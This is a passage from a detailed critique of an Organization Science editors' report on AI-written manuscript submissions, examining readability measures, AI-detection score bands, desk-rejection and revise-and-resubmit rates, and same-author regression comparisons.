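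The report's best evidence for extra papers comes from a comparison of business schools. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 schools that had increased their publishing after the UTD list appeared with 48 that had not. After ChatGPT's launch, monthly submissions per school rose by about 0.10 more in the first group than in the second. Nearly all of the difference was in the bands above 15%, and low-scoring submissions changed by about the same amount in both groups. If the first group had only used AI to write more of its usual papers, its low-scoring submissions should have fallen further than the second group's.

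However, the effect is small, at about five papers a month across 48 schools, or fewer if a paper with authors at several schools counts more than once. Any increase from AI that was the same in both groups of schools cancels out, so the comparison does not show how many papers AI added in total. The responding schools may also have been growing faster for other reasons. When the editors left out the fast-growing schools of mainland China and Hong Kong, the difference shrank by a third.

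The editors could answer the question better from the journal's files than from the published totals. The files identify the authors, so the editors could check whether people submit more papers once they start using AI, compared with similar people who have not started. Kusumegi and colleagues made a similar comparison for preprints, which are manuscripts posted online before review. They found that researchers who adopted AI posted 36% more than those who did not, as Gartenberg and colleagues report. Even this design has a weakness, because people may start using AI just when they have a lot to write.

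The age of a project would also help show whether an AI-written paper would have been submitted without ChatGPT. If an earlier version was presented at a conference in 2021, or the data had already been collected by then, the paper would probably have arrived anyway. Records from other journals would show whether the extra submissions to Organization Science are additional papers or ones that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

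## Whether the writing became worse: the readability measures

Clear and muddled abstracts can both have high AI scores, so the scores alone can't show whether the writing got worse. To find out, Gartenberg and colleagues calculated nine statistics for each abstract. Their claim that writing quality has declined rests mainly on one of them, Flesch Reading Ease, a formula from the 1940s.

### The Flesch formula

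The formula combines the average length of a text's sentences with the average length of its words:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means easier text. Most ordinary prose scores between 0 and 100, but dense academic writing can score below 0. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, describe text that scores near 25 as very difficult and suited to professional and academic readers.

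Two sentences of nine words each show how the formula works. "Firms learn from failure when managers talk about it" has 13 syllables. It loses 9.1 points for sentence length and 122.2 for word length, which leaves a score of 75.5. "Organizational learning from failure is contingent upon managerial conceptualization" has 29 syllables. It loses the same 9.1 points for sentence length but 272.6 for word length, which leaves a score of −74.9.

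The 150-point gap comes entirely from the longer words. Sentence length alone would lower the first sentence's score that far only if the sentence ran to about 157 words. The score doesn't depend on meaning, so shuffling the words of either sentence into nonsense would leave it unchanged.

### The decline in the abstracts

From January 2013 until ChatGPT's launch, the average readability score of the journal's abstracts barely changed. It then fell steeply, and in January 2026 it was 1.28 SD lower than in January 2021. *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time* (Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues, 2017) found that scientific abstracts had been getting steadily harder to read, based on 709,577 abstracts published between 1881 and 2015. But that long-term decline does not easily explain a sudden drop in late 2022 at Organization Science, where scores had been stable for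 nearly ten years.

The abstracts with the most AI writing are the hardest to read. Since ChatGPT's launch, those in the 0–15% AI band have averaged 0.04 SD on Flesch, compared with −0.33 in the 15–30% band, −0.61 in the 30–70% band and −1.27 above 70%. The correlation between AI score and readability is about −0.4, so AI scores account for roughly 16% of the variation between abstracts. The bands overlap a good deal. If the scores in each band are normally distributed with an SD of 1, a random abstract from the highest band would be easier to read than one from the lowest about 18% of the time.

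The 1.28 SD decline is between two single months, and the average decline is much smaller. Abstracts submitted since the launch average −0.25 SD when the four band averages are weighted by number of submissions. The average over all years is about zero by construction, so abstracts from before the launch must have averaged about 0.12. By our calculation, the average abstract since the launch is about 0.37 SD harder to read than before. Nearly nine tenths of that decline comes from abstracts with AI scores above 15%, which fits the editors' claim that AI-written text accounts for nearly all of it.

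Readability should be lower than this average at the end of the period, because AI use kept growing, but the band averages are too high to produce a decline of 1.28 SD. Even if only 30% of abstracts were still in the lowest band by January 2026 (roughly the share that Newport gives) and all the others were in the highest, the month's average would be about −0.88, or 1.0 SD below the level before the launch.

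One or both of the two months may have been unusual. Gartenberg and colleagues list an abstract almost 13 SD below the average, and one such abstract would lower the average of a month with 100 submissions by 0.13 SD. Such extreme scores may come from formatting. If a program misses the sentence breaks in a 200-word abstract, it treats the whole text as one sentence and deducts 203 points. Abstracts within the same band may also have become harder to read over time, as authors moved to newer AI models. The editors could check this by graphing each band's readability year by year.

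Some early readers of the report suggested that the poor writing reflects on the authors and not on the AI. The editors' appendix contains a good test of this, because it compares manuscripts by the same author. Without adjustment, going from an AI score of 0 to 1 is associated with a drop of 1.36 SD in readability. Among manuscripts by the same author, after adjusting for the quarter and the editor, the drop is 0.95 SD, so most of the difference remains. The comparison does not rule out that authors turn to AI for papers they are in a hurry to finish, or that a different co-author wrote the abstract.

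*The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that US federal grant proposals and awards also have lower Flesch scores when AI was more involved in writing them.

### The other eight measures

Three of the other measures are readability formulas like Flesch. A fourth counts nominalizations, which *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) defines as nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "operation" from "operate". According to that paper, research has consistently found that AI-generated text contains more nominalizations than human writing. We calculated the results in this table by applying the editors' definitions to the two example sentences.

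| Measure | What it is based on | "Firms learn…" | "Organizational learning…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | Words per sentence and syllables per word | 75.5 | −74.9 |
| Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level | The same two quantities, converted to a US school grade | 5.0 | 25.9 |
| Gunning FOG Index | Words per sentence and the share of words with three or more syllables | 8.0 | 21.4 |
| SMOG Index | Number of words with three or more syllables per sentence | 8.8 | 14.6 |
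| Nominalizations | Words per sentence with endings such as -tion, -ment and -ity | 0 | 1 |

A higher number means harder text on every measure except Flesch Reading Ease. The editors compared manuscripts that the same editor handled in the same quarter. Abstracts with higher AI scores were worse on all five measures and had a higher percentage of jargon, counted as words that match a list of more than 70 terms, including "synergy", "paradigm" and "utilize".

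Abstracts with more AI writing did better on the remaining three measures. They had fewer passive sentences, less hedging, and more specific language. Gartenberg and colleagues describe AI text as more direct and specific but harder to read.

These last three measures are fairly crude. The appendix describes a passive sentence as one with a form of "to be" followed by a past participle, which it identifies by the endings -ed, -en or -t. Taken literally, that rule would count "is contingent" as passive. The specificity score counts numbers and sample sizes, but also theory words such as "equilibrium" and "proposition". The list of hedges includes "may" and "might", but also "we argue", which is a normal way to introduce a claim. Less hedging is also not always better. The editors mention that it could be a sign of overconfidence, and dropping "may" from an uncertain finding makes an abstract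 less accurate.

### How independent the measures are

Some early readers doubted that these measures capture writing quality. The editors reply that "all traditional writing quality metrics show a significant decline" with AI use. They add that this result conflicts with a very strong belief in their field that AI improves writing.

The agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them depend on word length. Flesch Reading Ease and the grade level use identical inputs with different weights. FOG and SMOG replace the syllable average with a count of long words. Nominalization endings also add syllables, and many of the jargon terms are long. A single use of "conceptualization" worsens a sentence's score on all five measures in the table. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) also notes that the standard readability scores tend to correlate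 because they quantify similar things.

The six measures that got worse therefore mostly reflect one finding, that AI-written abstracts use longer words. Passive voice, hedging and specificity overlap least with word length, and all three improved.

Agreement among readability formulas proves little, because formulas built from similar ingredients can all miss the same thing. Rangarajan and Krishnan applied 15 readability formulas to abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and all 15 showed the abstracts becoming harder to read between 1987 and 2024. But when the researchers had six AI language models rate the same abstracts, the models rated readability as roughly stable until 2022 and better after that. The models' ratings may be biased toward the kind of prose that other models produce, so they do not show that the formulas are wrong.

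#### Longer words in simpler sentences

*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026) examined each component of the readability formulas separately, using about 639,000 abstracts of preprints in AI, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine, dated up to April 2026. In all four fields, readability scores worsened faster after November 2022 than before. Longer words accounted for 54% of the change in the grade-level trend in medicine and for 80% to 94% in the other three fields. Sentence length contributed little in those three, and in medicine it shifted toward easier text.

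Sentence structure became simpler. Hubarava and Ineichen measured how deeply phrases were nested inside one another, and the maximum depth decreased in all four fields relative to the earlier trend. This conflicts with the editors' summary of their results in the essay that Newport quotes, where they write that AI uses "more complex sentence structures". None of the editors' nine measures examines sentence structure, except indirectly through length. AI-written submissions to Organization Science may still differ from preprints in this respect, but the published figures do not show it.

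A text can also score worse without using longer words. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, found that recent papers use "of" and "a" less and pack more nouns together. In its example, "adaptation of the user interface" becomes "user interface adaptation", which raises the average from 2.2 syllables per word to 3.0. By our calculation, that difference alone would lower a text's Flesch score by 68 points if it ran through the whole text. The lower score reflects a real difficulty here, because the reader has to work out how the nouns relate to each other. The conference removed its page limits in 2021, so AI is not the only possible cause of the change.

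### Whether readers find the text harder

Researchers were questioning the use of Flesch for academic writing long before ChatGPT. According to a summary by the European Association of Science Editors (EASE, 2016), Hartley (2016) argued in *Is time up for the Flesch measure of reading ease?* that the measure was outdated, unreliable and often used inappropriately. Specialists need technical terms, many of which are long, but a management scholar reads the six-syllable word "organizational" without effort.

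Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight readability formulas with readers' ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Flesch Reading Ease correlated with the ratings at 0.29, FOG at 0.21 and the grade level at only 0.16. Five AI models did better, at 0.45 to 0.56. Readers gave 4.05 to a summary about a new breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome. Most formulas placed it at college level or higher, probably because of its medical terms, although it described the condition as "a very serious lung disease".

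These summaries were meant for general readers, so the results may not carry over to academics reading about their own field. A sample of 60 also leaves a wide margin of error. The formulas did better in *Readability Reconsidered* (2025), which compared many measures with human ratings in five collections of texts. Flesch-type formulas correlated with the ratings at roughly 0.3 to 0.6 in most of the collections, although the best AI-based measures matched human judgement more closely. The Flesch score seems to be somewhat related to how hard a text is, but a drop in the score is a weak guide to how much harder readers will find it.

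In studies that asked people directly, they have tended to prefer text edited by AI. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific texts with versions that an AI model had been told to improve. On a scale from −2 to 2, where negative numbers favour the AI version, the average for clarity was −0.44. This is a moderate preference, and raters preferred the human original for many of the texts. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of readers preferred AI-edited abstracts, while 27–28% preferred human-written ones and a similar share preferred fully AI-generated ones. The preference for AI-edited abstracts came mostly from participants who had information about how each abstract was written, so it may partly reflect what they thought of AI.

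If these preferences hold for management research, a lower Flesch score does not necessarily mean that readers will find an abstract less clear. But readers can find a text clear and still learn little from it. In the passage Newport quotes, the editors describe manuscripts that look the same as ever but leave readers puzzling over their meaning. Neither Flesch scores nor asking people which version they prefer would detect that. A better test would have management scholars read unlabeled abstracts of the same papers, written with and without AI, and then answer questions about the argument.

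### Whether harder text means worse research

Thiel, the EDHEC professor who questioned the editors' interpretation of the 30–70% band, objects that the Flesch score measures Anglo-American preferences for short sentences, common words, active voice and linear arguments. In Thiel's view, a researcher trained in the German philosophical tradition or at a French grande école may score badly and still have a great deal to say. The score can predict how easily an idea will spread among readers with those preferences, Thiel argues, but it can't measure the idea's depth or precision.

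The Flesch score favours short words and sentences, though it does not measure active voice or the order of an argument. Writing traditions differ in how much they value short words and sentences, which could explain why some authors score lower than others. This is a less convincing explanation for the decline since 2022, because authors' training did not suddenly change when ChatGPT came out.

More directly, the editors' appendix shows that abstracts by teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries are only 0.09 SD less readable than those by other teams. That is less than a tenth of the 0.95 SD difference between manuscripts by the same author with AI scores of 0 and 1. Where authors work is only a rough guide to their training, and an abstract leaves little room for a distinctive style of argument, but a cultural difference this small can't account for much of the decline.

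Thiel's point about intellectual content is stronger. The nine measures don't assess whether an abstract has an original idea or a sound argument. Gartenberg and colleagues accept that writing is only one aspect of a manuscript's quality and use editors' decisions as evidence about the rest. Less readable manuscripts are desk-rejected slightly more often. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that the most-cited tenth of NeurIPS papers scored only 2.1 points higher on Flesch than the least-cited tenth.

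The editors also care about the prose because they see writing as "a form of thinking". In their follow-up essay in Organization Science, they argue that authors who struggle with an argument on the page have the chance to draw on their experience and make new connections. On this view, an author who hands the writing to AI may also lose some of the thinking. Thiel agrees that unclear writing sometimes comes from unclear thought. But readability scores can't distinguish an author who skipped the thinking from one who worked out a complex argument and then had AI write it up in long words.

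None of the nine measures counts grammatical mistakes either, and fixing these may be why so many academics believe AI improves their prose. "Firm learn from failure when manager talk about it" has 13 syllables, as does the correct version, and also scores 75.5. An author who struggles with English may use AI to remove dozens of errors, while the Flesch score may reflect only a few longer words. The editors and the academics who doubt their result could therefore both be right about what AI did to the text.

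Gartenberg and colleagues blame the decline on people using AI to replace their own writing and editing, and do not think AI has to make writing worse. The band averages are compatible with this, since readability is much higher in the 15–30% band than above 70%. But even the lighter users' abstracts were less readable than those in the lowest band.

### Newer models

The words typical of AI writing change quickly. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) had models write Korean abstracts for the same 100 titles. It tracked a group of words typical of 2024 models, including the verbs for "contribute" and "emphasise". Two models from that generation used each of these words in 33% to 77% of their abstracts. Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, used each in 6% to 20%, and a 2026 model from OpenAI in 1% to 6%. The newer models relied on other words instead.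 A fixed list of jargon, like the one the editors used, could therefore show an improvement when a new model has only replaced one set of stock phrases with another.

Hubarava and Ineichen found that "delve", a word widely associated with ChatGPT, became much more common in English preprints and then less common, while the number of syllables per word kept rising. They do not attribute either change to AI alone, since translation software, editorial practices and fashions in writing may also have contributed.

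If a model wrote in shorter words, its abstracts would score better on Flesch but would not necessarily be easier to understand. Cachola and colleagues cite earlier work showing that small changes to a text can raise its readability score without making it much more readable. The journal's data end in February 2026, and Gartenberg and colleagues think the link they found between AI writing and low quality may change as models improve at writing.

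## What editors decided about AI-written manuscripts

Gartenberg and colleagues used the journal's decisions to judge what readability formulas miss. For the 4,715 initial submissions that arrived after ChatGPT's launch, they sorted the outcomes by AI band. We calculated the last two rows of this table from their counts.

| | 0–15% | 15–30% | 30–70% | Above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial submissions | 2,754 | 771 | 717 | 473 |
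| Desk rejections | 43.7% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 69.6% |
| Manuscripts sent to reviewers | 1,550 | 471 | 310 | 144 |
| Revise-and-resubmits, as a share of all submissions | 11.9% | 13.1% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Reviewed manuscripts with no decision yet | 97 | 58 | 48 | 46 |
| Revise-and-resubmits, as a share of reviewed manuscripts with a decision | 22.6% | 24.5% | 15.3% | 15.3% |

A manuscript in the lowest band was nearly four times as likely to receive a revise-and-resubmit as one in the highest. But the journal rejects most manuscripts regardless of how they were written, and even in the lowest band only about one in eight received a revise-and-resubmit.

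### The size of the gap

Gartenberg and colleagues write that manuscripts scoring above 30% have desk-rejection rates "nearly 30 percentage points higher" than those below, a relative increase of 60% to 80%. Their own counts show a gap of only 19 points, a relative increase of 45%. Editors desk-rejected 1,504 of the 3,525 manuscripts below 30% (42.7%) and 736 of the 1,190 above it (61.8%).

The published figures match only the manuscripts that scored above 70%. Their desk-rejection rate was 26 percentage points higher than that of the lowest band and 31 points higher than that of the 15–30% band. Most manuscripts that scored above 30% were in the 30–70% band, where the desk-rejection rate was only 14 points higher than for manuscripts below 30%.

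The 15–30% band did slightly better than the band with little or no AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues tested the difference in revise-and-resubmits and found it could easily be chance (p = 0.387). They did not report a test for desk rejections, where the gap is 4.8 points. By our calculation, chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. Experience with the journal, rather than a little AI, may explain why this band did better. According to the report's appendix, teams with more previous submissions to the journal were slightly more likely to score in this band, and they may know better what its editors want.

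The editors call 30% a "sharp divide". Thiel suspects that the divide partly reflects where they drew the line, and four bands are too few to tell. If the desk-rejection rate rose smoothly from an AI score of about 20% upwards, the table would look much the same. A graph of the rate at every five points of AI score would show whether it jumps at 30%.

### Manuscripts still under review

The 3.2% for the highest band will probably rise. Editors had rejected 83 of the band's 144 reviewed manuscripts and invited 15 back, leaving 46 with neither outcome. Authors may have withdrawn a few, but most were probably still waiting for a decision when the data ended. In the lowest band, only 97 of 1,550 reviewed manuscripts had neither outcome. The difference makes sense because heavily AI-written manuscripts became common late in the period and reviewing takes months.

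If the undecided manuscripts turn out like the decided ones, the highest band's rate will rise from 3.2% to about 4.7% and the lowest band's from 11.9% to about 12.7%. The gap would still be large, and it would close only if editors invited back nearly all of the 46.

The report counts undecided manuscripts as not rejected, which makes its overall rejection rates for the lowest and highest bands of AI writing look similar, at 84.6% and 87.1%. Among manuscripts with a decision, the rates are 87.6% and 96.5%. The editors' phrase "near-universal rejection rates of AI-driven writing" therefore fits the highest band, though the rejection rate was also high in the lowest.

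Manuscripts with AI scores below 30% were 1.5 times as likely to advance at each stage as those scoring above 30%. At the desk, 57% of the lower-scoring manuscripts advanced, compared with 38% of the higher-scoring ones. Among reviewed manuscripts with a decision, 23% of the lower-scoring group received a revise-and-resubmit, compared with 15% of the higher-scoring group, a statistically significant difference. The two highest-scoring bands did equally well after review, so the top band's additional disadvantage arose at the desk, although its result after review is based on only 15 revise-and-resubmit invitations.

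### What changes when other factors are held constant

AI-heavy manuscripts differed from others in ways besides their prose, such as arriving later and often coming from different places. Gartenberg and colleagues accounted for some of these differences with regressions on all initial submissions since January 2021 that had the necessary data. The AI coefficient is the difference in the probability of rejection between a manuscript whose abstract has an AI score of 0 and one whose abstract has a score of 1, so a coefficient of 0.299 means a difference of 29.9 percentage points.

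| Factors held constant | AI coefficient for desk rejection |
|---|---|
| Readability | 0.299 |
| Readability and quarter | 0.266 |
| Readability, quarter and whether the whole team works outside English-speaking countries | 0.187 |
| All of these and the editor | 0.188 |

The quarter of submission matters because desk rejection became more common over time. The average rate implied by the first regression, combined with the counts after ChatGPT's launch, suggests that editors desk-rejected about a third of initial submissions in 2021 and 2022. After the launch they desk-rejected 48%, and 44% even in the lowest AI band. The new editor-in-chief's faster process, the larger number of submissions, or AI use that the abstracts did not reveal may have contributed to the increase. AI-heavy manuscripts were more likely to arrive when desk rejection was more common, and comparing manuscripts from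 the same quarter removes that disadvantage.

The link between AI writing and desk rejection shrinks most after controlling for where the team works. Teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries had more AI writing and more desk rejections, so part of the apparent effect of AI was a difference between teams. Controlling for the editor changes almost nothing, so the link isn't due to AI-heavy manuscripts happening to go to harsher editors.

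Readability had a much smaller effect. Manuscripts whose abstracts were one standard deviation (SD) easier to read on the Flesch scale were 2.3 percentage points less likely to be desk-rejected. Abstracts in the highest band are 1.31 SD harder to read than those in the lowest, which would account for about 3 points of the 26-point gap in desk rejections. The measured decline in readability therefore explains very little of the rejections, although WashU presented them as a result of declining writing quality. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that editors and reviewers saw other weaknesses in these manuscripts. That is plausible, but some of those weaknesses could still be in the prose, because Flesch scores don't measure most of what makes writing bad.

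The AI score is also a poor predictor of what editors will decide about any one manuscript. Together with readability, it accounts for only 3.4% of the variation in desk rejections.

For manuscripts that reached reviewers, the AI coefficient on rejection is smaller, between 0.07 and 0.11 depending on which other variables the regression includes. A smaller coefficient is to be expected, because editors had already desk-rejected the weakest manuscripts. Judging by the number of observations, this regression also seems to count manuscripts still under review as not rejected. That would make the coefficient somewhat too low, since so many AI-heavy manuscripts were still awaiting a decision.

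### Manuscripts by the same author

None of these regressions can separate the effect of AI from the ability or experience of the people who use it. In a more telling comparison in the editors' appendix, Gartenberg and colleagues took 2,447 manuscripts by first authors with at least two submissions and tested whether an author's manuscripts with more AI writing fared worse than the same author's other manuscripts. The table gives the AI coefficients in percentage points, with approximate 95% ranges that we calculated from the published standard errors.

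| Decision | Comparing different authors | Comparing manuscripts by the same first author | Range for the same-author estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk rejection | 25 | 5.5 | −6 to 17 |
| Rejection at any stage | 14 | 4 | −3 to 10 |
| Rejection after review | 17 | 10 | −10 to 30 |

None of the estimates that compare the same author's manuscripts with and without AI is statistically significant. These comparisons are the report's most important evidence about cause, because AI can't be the main reason for the rejections if an author's manuscripts fare about equally well either way. The editors mention this result in one sentence of the main text and discuss it in an endnote.

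For desk rejections, the estimate fell by almost four fifths, and its range excludes the original 25 points, so author characteristics do seem to explain most of the gap at the desk. But a non-significant estimate doesn't rule out an effect of AI. The data are still compatible with an effect of 10 or 15 points, which would matter to many authors.

The same-author comparison is much less informative about decisions after review. Its estimate of 10 points is at least as large as the AI coefficients from the main regressions at this stage, but it is not statistically significant because only 1,371 manuscripts were available. The uncertainty is so large that the true effect could be a substantial harm, a modest benefit or zero.

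The comparison may also understate any harm, for two reasons. First, the estimate depends almost entirely on authors whose AI scores differ between manuscripts, which makes errors in the scores matter more. If two abstracts by the same author score 5% and 25%, much of the difference may be detector error, which pulls the estimated effect towards zero. Second, an author's AI-heavy manuscript will usually be the later one, and it may be better because the author learned from an earlier rejection. That could hide some damage from AI. The regression adjusts for changes that affected everyone in a given quarter, but not for an individual author's improvement.

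Gartenberg and colleagues add that in same-author comparisons "the effect of writing quality remains significant and negative". The table they cite does not test whether readability influences editors when the author is held constant, because readability is the table's outcome variable. The table shows a drop in readability of about one standard deviation. At 2.3 percentage points per standard deviation, that drop would raise the chance of desk rejection by only about two points, far too little for the same-author comparison to detect.

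### Why AI-heavy manuscripts fare worse

Gartenberg and colleagues suggest two ways AI use may be linked to weak manuscripts. Authors whose manuscript is already weak may turn to AI as a last resort, hoping that polished prose will make up for work they have not done. Or AI may help make a manuscript weak because its authors accept what it writes without much scrutiny, which the editors call "cognitive surrender", a term from Shaw and Nave (2026). The manuscripts may also be no worse than others, and editors may dislike their style or be biased against their authors.

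#### Weak manuscripts attract AI

This explanation fits the same-author result best, but only in one version. If authors who tend to write weaker manuscripts also use AI more, the gap should shrink when each author's manuscripts are compared with one another, as it did. If authors saved AI for their own weakest manuscripts, as the last-resort explanation implies, their AI-heavy manuscripts should still do clearly worse than their others. The desk-rejection figures only faintly support that.

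Reviews from ICLR, a leading AI conference, also suggest that manuscripts with AI writing are weaker on average. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, compared the scores that submissions received in 2024 and 2025. Reviewers who wrote without detectable AI help gave an average rating of 5.12 to papers without detected AI writing and 4.15 to papers with it, a gap of more than half a standard deviation. Papers with detected AI writing scored lower on both soundness and presentation, and the gap in soundness was slightly larger relative to the usual spread of scores. Sharma and colleagues warn that less experienced authors may both use AI more and produce weaker work for unrelated reasons.

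#### AI weakens manuscripts

The editors hold that writing is a form of thinking. If so, authors who delegate it may never notice a gap in their reasoning. Gartenberg and colleagues cite experiments by Shaw and Nave in which using AI made people more confident regardless of the quality of the result. An overconfident author might well submit a manuscript that needs another month of work.

If AI-written manuscripts were desk-rejected mainly because their authors had not thought through the argument, the same author should do worse with such a paper than with one written by hand. The same-author comparison is consistent with a moderate effect of this kind, but not with one as large as the gap between authors.

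An experiment could better show how drafting with AI affects editors' decisions. Researchers could recruit authors with comparable projects, randomly assign half of them to draft with AI, and have editors judge the complete manuscripts without knowing which ones were drafted that way. The journal's records can't substitute for this experiment because authors chose for themselves when to use AI.

#### Editors react to the style or the author

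Gartenberg and colleagues think it unlikely, given the period their data cover, that editors recognised the manuscripts as AI-written, but they don't test this. Their view is more plausible for 2023 than for the winter of 2025–26, when four of the journal's editors were studying AI writing in its submissions. If recognition mattered, the penalty for a high AI score should have grown as editors learned the signs. Estimating the penalty separately for each year would show whether it did.

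Editors can be put off by AI prose without recognising it as AI. According to Thiel, academics used to Anglo-American writing may mistake an unfamiliar, dense style for a lack of substance. But the readability figures don't suggest that editors screened heavily on density, at least as Flesch measures it. Abstracts in the highest band that survived averaged −1.09 SD, only slightly better than the band's overall average of −1.27 and far below the lowest band's 0.04.

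*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of prose more directly. Researchers edited abstracts for an imaginary conference. Some of the abstracts were written by people, and others were generated by AI from the same research. Other experts then voted to accept or reject the edited versions without knowing their origin. An abstract's origin made no difference to the votes. Careful stylistic editing seemed to help, especially when the researchers knew they were editing AI text. This is some evidence that AI prose alone doesn't cause rejection when the research behind it is the same. But the reviewers saw only abstracts, and a person had edited each one, so the experiment can't show how editors respond to thirty pages of unedited AI text.

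Real reviews offer a similar hint. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), which summarises conference research by Sharma and colleagues, reports that human reviewers gave lower ratings to weak papers that contained detectable AI text, but not to strong papers that did. A general dislike of AI prose should have lowered the ratings of both.

Bias against authors is harder to rule out. Some editors know who the authors are, and comparing submissions by the same author would remove any tendency to favour well-known names, just as it removes differences in ability. Gartenberg and colleagues acknowledge this in their endnote. The journal's reviewers work double-blind, so their recommendations would provide a cleaner test. The journal has them on file, but the report does not break them down by AI score.

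The desk rejections seem to come mostly from differences between authors who rely on AI and those who don't, though AI may do some additional harm. The published tables don't show whether editors rejected the AI users' manuscripts because the work was weaker or because the names were less familiar.

### Whether the cause matters

Thiel argues that the same-author result could have been the report's headline. On this reading, the link between AI and rejection is "entirely about who uses AI heavily", so recommendations to reduce AI use may miss the real problem. The ranges around the estimates are too wide to support "entirely", but Thiel is right that the finding deserved more prominence, particularly because the editors tell authors that AI writing is "making papers worse".

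In an endnote written before Thiel's article appeared, the editors in effect answer it. They argue that the journal receives too many AI submissions, and that the consequence is much the same whether the technology or the kind of author who adopts it explains the rejections. This is correct as a point about workload, because a deputy editor has to read a weak manuscript whatever made it weak.

What the journal should do depends on why manuscripts written with AI are rejected more often. If AI damages manuscripts, authors would submit better ones without it, and the journal could reasonably urge them not to use it. If weaker authors simply use AI more, the same advice would leave the journal with manuscripts it would still reject, although perhaps fewer of them, since they would take longer to write. The cause also matters for using AI scores to decide which manuscripts deserve extra scrutiny,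 which the editors cautiously support. A score that mainly identifies inexperienced or less well-known authors might help editors predict rejection, but it would also add a hurdle for those authors.

The editors write that the data clearly show editors usually reject heavily AI-generated submissions. They hope the high rejection rates will discourage authors who use AI strategically, and in their follow-up essay they suggest that this signal "may even correct this behavior over time".

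An author might offset the lower success rate of AI-written manuscripts by submitting more of them. At the projected rates above, a manuscript in the highest band has about a 4.7% chance of a revise-and-resubmit, compared with 12.7% in the lowest. An author who can write three manuscripts with AI in the time one used to take would have about a 13% chance of at least one invitation, roughly the same as before, and a higher chance with four. This calculation assumes that the three outcomes are independent and that the average rates apply to this author, neither of which is quite true. If the same-author result is right, using AI reduces a given author's chances by less than the averages imply, so fewer extra manuscripts could be enough to make up the difference.

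### Where the manuscripts ended up

The journal's published articles show little AI writing so far, which the editors find reassuring, though a few abstracts scored between 15% and 30%.

The journal will probably publish more AI writing. Of the 485 manuscripts that received a revise-and-resubmit after ChatGPT's launch, 156 had abstracts scoring above 15%, and 55 of those scored above 30%. Some will fail in later rounds, and authors may rewrite their abstracts. But most accepted articles go through this stage, so at least one of the 55 will very likely appear in the journal over the next few years.

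The editors also searched journals for the manuscripts they had rejected. They found 1.9% of those in the highest AI band (about eight of 412) and 0.8% of those in the lowest (about 33 of 4,180), and concluded that heavily AI-written papers "can find publication homes at peer-reviewed outlets". At the lowest band's rate, they would have found about three from the highest band, so the difference is roughly five papers.

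Both rates also seem too low. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that many of the manuscripts are still under review elsewhere. That may be true of those rejected in 2025, but the lowest band includes almost all the rejections from 2021 and 2022, whose authors have had years to publish them. The search probably missed many papers, perhaps because authors often change the title before trying another journal. The report does not explain how the editors matched rejected manuscripts to published articles. If AI users change their titles less often, or submit to journals that publish faster, the search would find more of their papers even if those papers were no more likely to be published eventually.

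The report contradicts itself about which manuscripts were most likely to appear in any journal. It first names those with very low AI scores, a claim WashU repeated, and then those in the highest score band. More of the low-scoring manuscripts were published, but a larger share of the high-scoring ones were, which may explain the contradiction. Some of the low-scoring manuscripts appeared in the best journals in the field, but the editors found none from the highest band in a selective journal.

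## Which authors and schools sent the AI-written papers

Gartenberg and colleagues link the AI-written submissions to three groups: teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries, newcomers, and schools that published more after the UTD list appeared. A group can use AI heavily without submitting more papers, so heavy use alone doesn't show that the group drove the increase. The editors tested whether submissions grew faster from some groups of schools than from others. They didn't run that test for the two groups of authors, and looked mainly at their rejections instead.

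### Teams outside English-speaking countries

The editors put a manuscript in this group if none of its authors worked in an English-speaking country. The English-speaking countries they name are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, South Africa and New Zealand. They expected teams in this group to include fewer native English speakers and to use AI more for help with language.

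The editors call the measure noisy. It counts a British professor at a business school in Paris as a non-native writer and a Chinese doctoral student in Chicago as a native one. A single co-author at an American university is enough to move a team of five out of the non-native group. The editors mention that English is an official language in Hong Kong, and they do not include Ireland or Singapore among the countries they name. Mistakes like these mix native and non-native writers, so the true difference between them could be larger than the measured one.

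The report's main text doesn't give AI scores by location, but we can estimate the link between the two from its regressions on desk rejection. Using the other coefficients and the fall in the AI coefficient when the editors added location, we calculate that about 34% of manuscripts with an AI score of 0 came from these teams, compared with about 58% of those with a score of 1. This estimate compares manuscripts of similar readability from the same quarter and assumes that the share rises linearly with the AI score.

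Teams with no author in an English-speaking country sent a disproportionate share of the AI-heavy manuscripts, but about four in ten of even the most AI-heavy ones had at least one author in such a country.

Research on other fields has found similar patterns. Tech & Learning's *Academics Use AI To Write Papers Too, Says New Research* describes a study of 41,489 articles from 34 finance journals, led by Thomas Walther of Utrecht University. It found that words associated with AI became more common after ChatGPT's release, especially among authors from non-English-speaking countries and in lower-ranked journals. The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* reports that, among the preprint authors studied by Kusumegi and colleagues, non-native English speakers increased their output most after adopting AI. The editors did not compare changes in the number of papers across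 locations, so they have no equivalent result.

#### At the desk

Where the authors work predicts desk rejection much better than AI writing does. Among manuscripts from the same quarter with the same AI score and readability, editors were 32 percentage points more likely to desk-reject those from teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries. Going from an AI score of 0 to 1 adds 19 points to the probability of desk rejection. Adding location to the regression raises the share of variation it explains from 5.8% to 15.4%.

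We combined the coefficients into predicted rejection rates for an otherwise average manuscript. The last two columns cover only manuscripts that reached reviewers.

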